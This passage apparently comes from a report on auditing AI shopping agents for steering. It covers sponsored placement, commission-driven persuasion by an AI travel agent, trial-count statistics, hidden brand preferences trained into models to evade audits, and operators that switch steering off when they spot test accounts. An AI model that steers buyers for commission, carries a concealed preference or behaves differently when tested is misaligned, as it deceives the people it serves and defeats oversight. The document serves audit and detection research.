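A request for a good stapler has no single right answer, so ACES can show what sways an agent but usually not whether the buyer ends up worse off. In *CAVEAT*, Li and colleagues wrote each request so that exactly one product met all the requirements and was best on every stated preference, such as the lowest price or weight, which made any other purchase a measurable loss.

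The eight selling devices were tested together, and each was also tested alone in the general-retail shop. When all the devices were off, GPT-5.6 Sol at low reasoning effort bought the best product every time.

| Device switched on | Bought the best product |
|---|---|
| None | 100.0% |
| Sponsored placement | 63.3% |
| Ranking that favours some products | 75.0% |
| Fees that appear late | 83.3% |
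| Each of the other five, alone | 90.0–98.3% |
| All eight | 51.7% |

The individual losses from the first three devices add up to 78 points, but all eight together cause a loss of only 48 because their effects overlap, as those of the praise and the repair note did in the replay.

Position here affected whether agents bought a product, not only whether they looked at it. The researchers moved one inferior product from its normal place to a sponsored slot near the top. Before the move, agents looked at it in 45 of 60 runs and never bought it. Afterwards, they looked at it in all 60 runs and bought it in 48.

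The auditor's request can also act as a cue. In the large catalogue, Li and colleagues asked for a product that was best on two qualities, without giving either priority, and changed only which quality came first. Among the products it had inspected, the agent bought the one that was best on the first-named quality in 45 of 50 runs with one order and 41 of 50 with the other. An auditor who always asks for "light weight and long battery life" might therefore accuse the seller of the lightest laptop of steering the agent, when the word order caused the choice.

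Operators can use the same kind of shop to test a remedy. Li and colleagues added software that made an agent write down the user's requirements before browsing and let it check for missing evidence before buying. In the large catalogue with all the devices on, this raised purchases of the best product from 0% to 80%. With similar advice in the agent's instructions, the figure was only 13.3%.

### A paired test for commission

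An operator that earns more from some products than others may tilt its agent's advice toward them. In *TourMart*, Liu proposes measuring this by giving the same simulated traveller two messages about the same holiday package. An AI travel agent told to maximise commission wrote one message, and the other was a template that stated the price, the commission rate and any extras. A second model read each message and rated things like how well the package seemed to fit. A fixed formula then turned the ratings into a decision to accept or reject the package.

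In 143 such pairs, the traveller accepted only after the commission message 12 times, and only after the plain message once. The difference in acceptance is

(12 − 1) / 143 = 7.69 percentage points

The other 130 pairs had the same outcome with both messages, so only 13 pairs show which message worked better. If the messages were equally persuasive, each of those 13 would be like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 1, in either direction, is

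2 × (13 + 1) / 2¹³ ≈ 0.003

When a different model read the messages, the difference was 3.5 points, which could have been chance. A larger run of 270 pairs with that model found a difference of 3.0 points, and all eight decisions that changed went the same way.

This is good evidence that the messages changed the simulated decisions, but it isn't an estimate for real travellers, because no person read the messages. Liu also selected cases in which the traveller was already close to the threshold for accepting, where a small influence can change the outcome. If one booking in ten were that close, and the messages made no difference to the rest, the effect over all bookings would be about 0.8 points.

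The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the commission either. An agent instructed to serve the traveller might also write a more persuasive message than a bare template, but the paired test didn't include such an agent. The model that wrote the commission messages was also poor at selling, with 55.9% of its messages counted as refusals or hedging, while the study's quality check allowed 20%.

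The test fixes the package in advance, so it can't detect an operator that steers customers by choosing which package to recommend. It also requires control over the agent's instructions, which an outside auditor of a live service won't have. That auditor can instead compare how often the agent recommends products that pay high and low commissions, but this would be weaker evidence because the products differ in other ways too.

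### How many trials a test needs

Suppose the auditor wants to know whether a sentence in C's listing raises its picks from a rate q to a rate p. Half the trials include the sentence and half don't. The number of trials needed in each half is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the test's power, its chance of detecting a real effect of that size, at 80%.

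| Effect on C's picks | Trials with the sentence, and again without it |
|---|---|
| From 20% to 40% | 79 |
| From 20% to 25% | about 1,090 |
| From 20% to 80%, but only on 2% of requests | about 17,800 |

The effect in the last row is the strongest of the three where it operates, but the hardest to find. Averaged over all requests, C's rate is

0.98 × 20% + 0.02 × 80% = 21.2%

and the auditor has to distinguish that from 20%. An auditor who knew which requests triggered the steering could test only those, and fewer than 20 trials of each kind would be enough. It therefore pays to think about where an operator or seller would gain most. In the flight-booking tests, for example, models pushed the sponsored flight harder on customers who seemed well off. Complaints and odd orders can also suggest where to look.

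A test with too few trials will often miss a real effect. Allouah and colleagues had an AI model rewrite product descriptions, and ran 200 trials before each change and 200 after. Three quarters of the rewrites had no statistically significant effect. But if agents choose a product 20% of the time before the rewrite, a test of this size reliably detects only gains of about 12 percentage points or more. The average gain was between 2.7 and 5.6 points, depending on the agent, so some of the rewrites that seemed to fail may have worked.

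Testing many products causes the opposite problem. If an auditor tests 500 products that nobody has steered, at the 5% level, chance alone will produce about

500 × 0.05 = 25

false alarms. Now suppose that 10 of the 500 really are steered and the test has 80% power. It will flag about 8 of those and about 24 or 25 innocent ones, so three out of four accusations would be wrong.

Repeating the test on the flagged products with fresh trials removes most of the false alarms. About 6 of the steered products and 1 of the innocent ones would be flagged again. The auditor could instead demand much stronger evidence the first time, by dividing the 5% threshold by 500. Detecting a rise from 20% to 25% would then take about 3,100 trials per product with the sentence and as many without it. Retesting takes fewer trials overall, because only about 33 products need a second round.

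### Preferences trained into a model

All these tests change something the agent reads. If training made the model favour seller C, the agent will keep choosing C even when the auditor makes all the listings neutral and shuffles their order.

The auditor can still swap the names. If A's listing, under C's name, gets the picks that C's own listing used to get, the model is responding to the name. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) describes an audit that swaps real and invented brand names in product descriptions to measure how much models favour familiar brands. An auditor could combine this with the price test to find out how much more a printer could cost under C's name than under an invented one.

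A preference for a name can be fair. The model may have learned from thousands of reviews that C's printers last longer, and a buyer might want it to use that knowledge. The auditor would need independent data on reliability to tell whether C's printers justify the premium.

Comparing models is the other main test available from outside. Given the same fitness watches in ACES, Claude Sonnet 4 chose a Fitbit Inspire 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time. An auditor can use a gap like this to decide where to look, but not to determine which model is closer to what buyers would want. Agreement between models is weak evidence of fairness, because models trained on largely the same web pages can share a preference.

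Somebody could also plant a preference deliberately. In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) gave a small Llama model a hidden preference for Fanta. They trained it on material unrelated to soft drinks to imitate the word probabilities of a copy instructed to favour the brand. Anyone who inspected the training text would have found nothing about Fanta. On other subjects, the model behaved like the original.

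Two automated auditors then questioned the model in 30 sessions each, knowing only that it might have some preference. One identified Fanta in 33% of its sessions and the other in 17%. An auditor can always run more sessions, but Talaei and colleagues warn against flagging a model after a single positive one, which is unreliable when the auditor doesn't know what the preference is.

Their own method compares the suspect model with the original it came from. They attached a small set of adjustable numbers to the original and trained only those numbers, so that the combined model imitated the suspect's word probabilities on 5,000 ordinary instructions. The attachment was too small to copy every difference between the models, so it picked up mainly the strongest and most consistent one. The combined model's answers then openly showed a preference for Fanta, which the two auditors identified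 in 100% and 67% of sessions. With a planted preference for owls, the method raised the identification rate from 37% to 70% for one auditor and from 13% to 30% for the other.

The method worked on small models, and it needs access to both the suspect model and the original. A firm that pays a supplier to customise an open model could use the method before deploying the customised version, but an outsider who can only send requests to a commercial agent could not.

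Outsiders are much better at detecting steering when they already suspect whom it favours. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) describes models trained to favour one particular person. Fixed sets of outside tests detected nothing until the auditors knew whom the models favoured. For the printer, a few hundred trials with exchanged names can show whether the agent favours seller C, but finding out whether it favours anyone at all may take more trials than is practical.

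### When a system recognises the test

An audit from outside assumes that the agent and the shops treat test purchases like real ones, which may be false even if no one intends to deceive. The mock shops in *CAVEAT* copy the defences of real platforms, and a visitor who sends 12 requests in ten seconds or 80 in five minutes must pass a robot check. The search for steering on 2% of requests takes about 35,600 trials in all. If each trial loaded ten pages and the auditor stayed just below the five-minute limit, the test would take more than two weeks. The model might change in that time, so alternating the two versions matters even more here than in a replay.

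An operator that wanted to hide steering could switch it off for accounts that look like an auditor's. These would be easy to recognise if they were new, made similar requests and sent them at regular intervals. Finding no steering is therefore weaker evidence than finding it, because the operator may have spotted the test.

The auditor can check whether the operator treats tests differently by comparing test purchases with real ones. Suppose the agent picks C's printer in 20% of tests and in 35% of similar orders from the firm's own records. The operator might be treating tests differently, but real buyers also have saved memories and word their requests in their own way. Volunteers can help separate these explanations by sending the auditor's randomised requests from their own accounts, at the pace of ordinary shopping. If they turn off the agent's memory for a random half of those requests,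 the auditor can see how much of the gap comes from saved memories.
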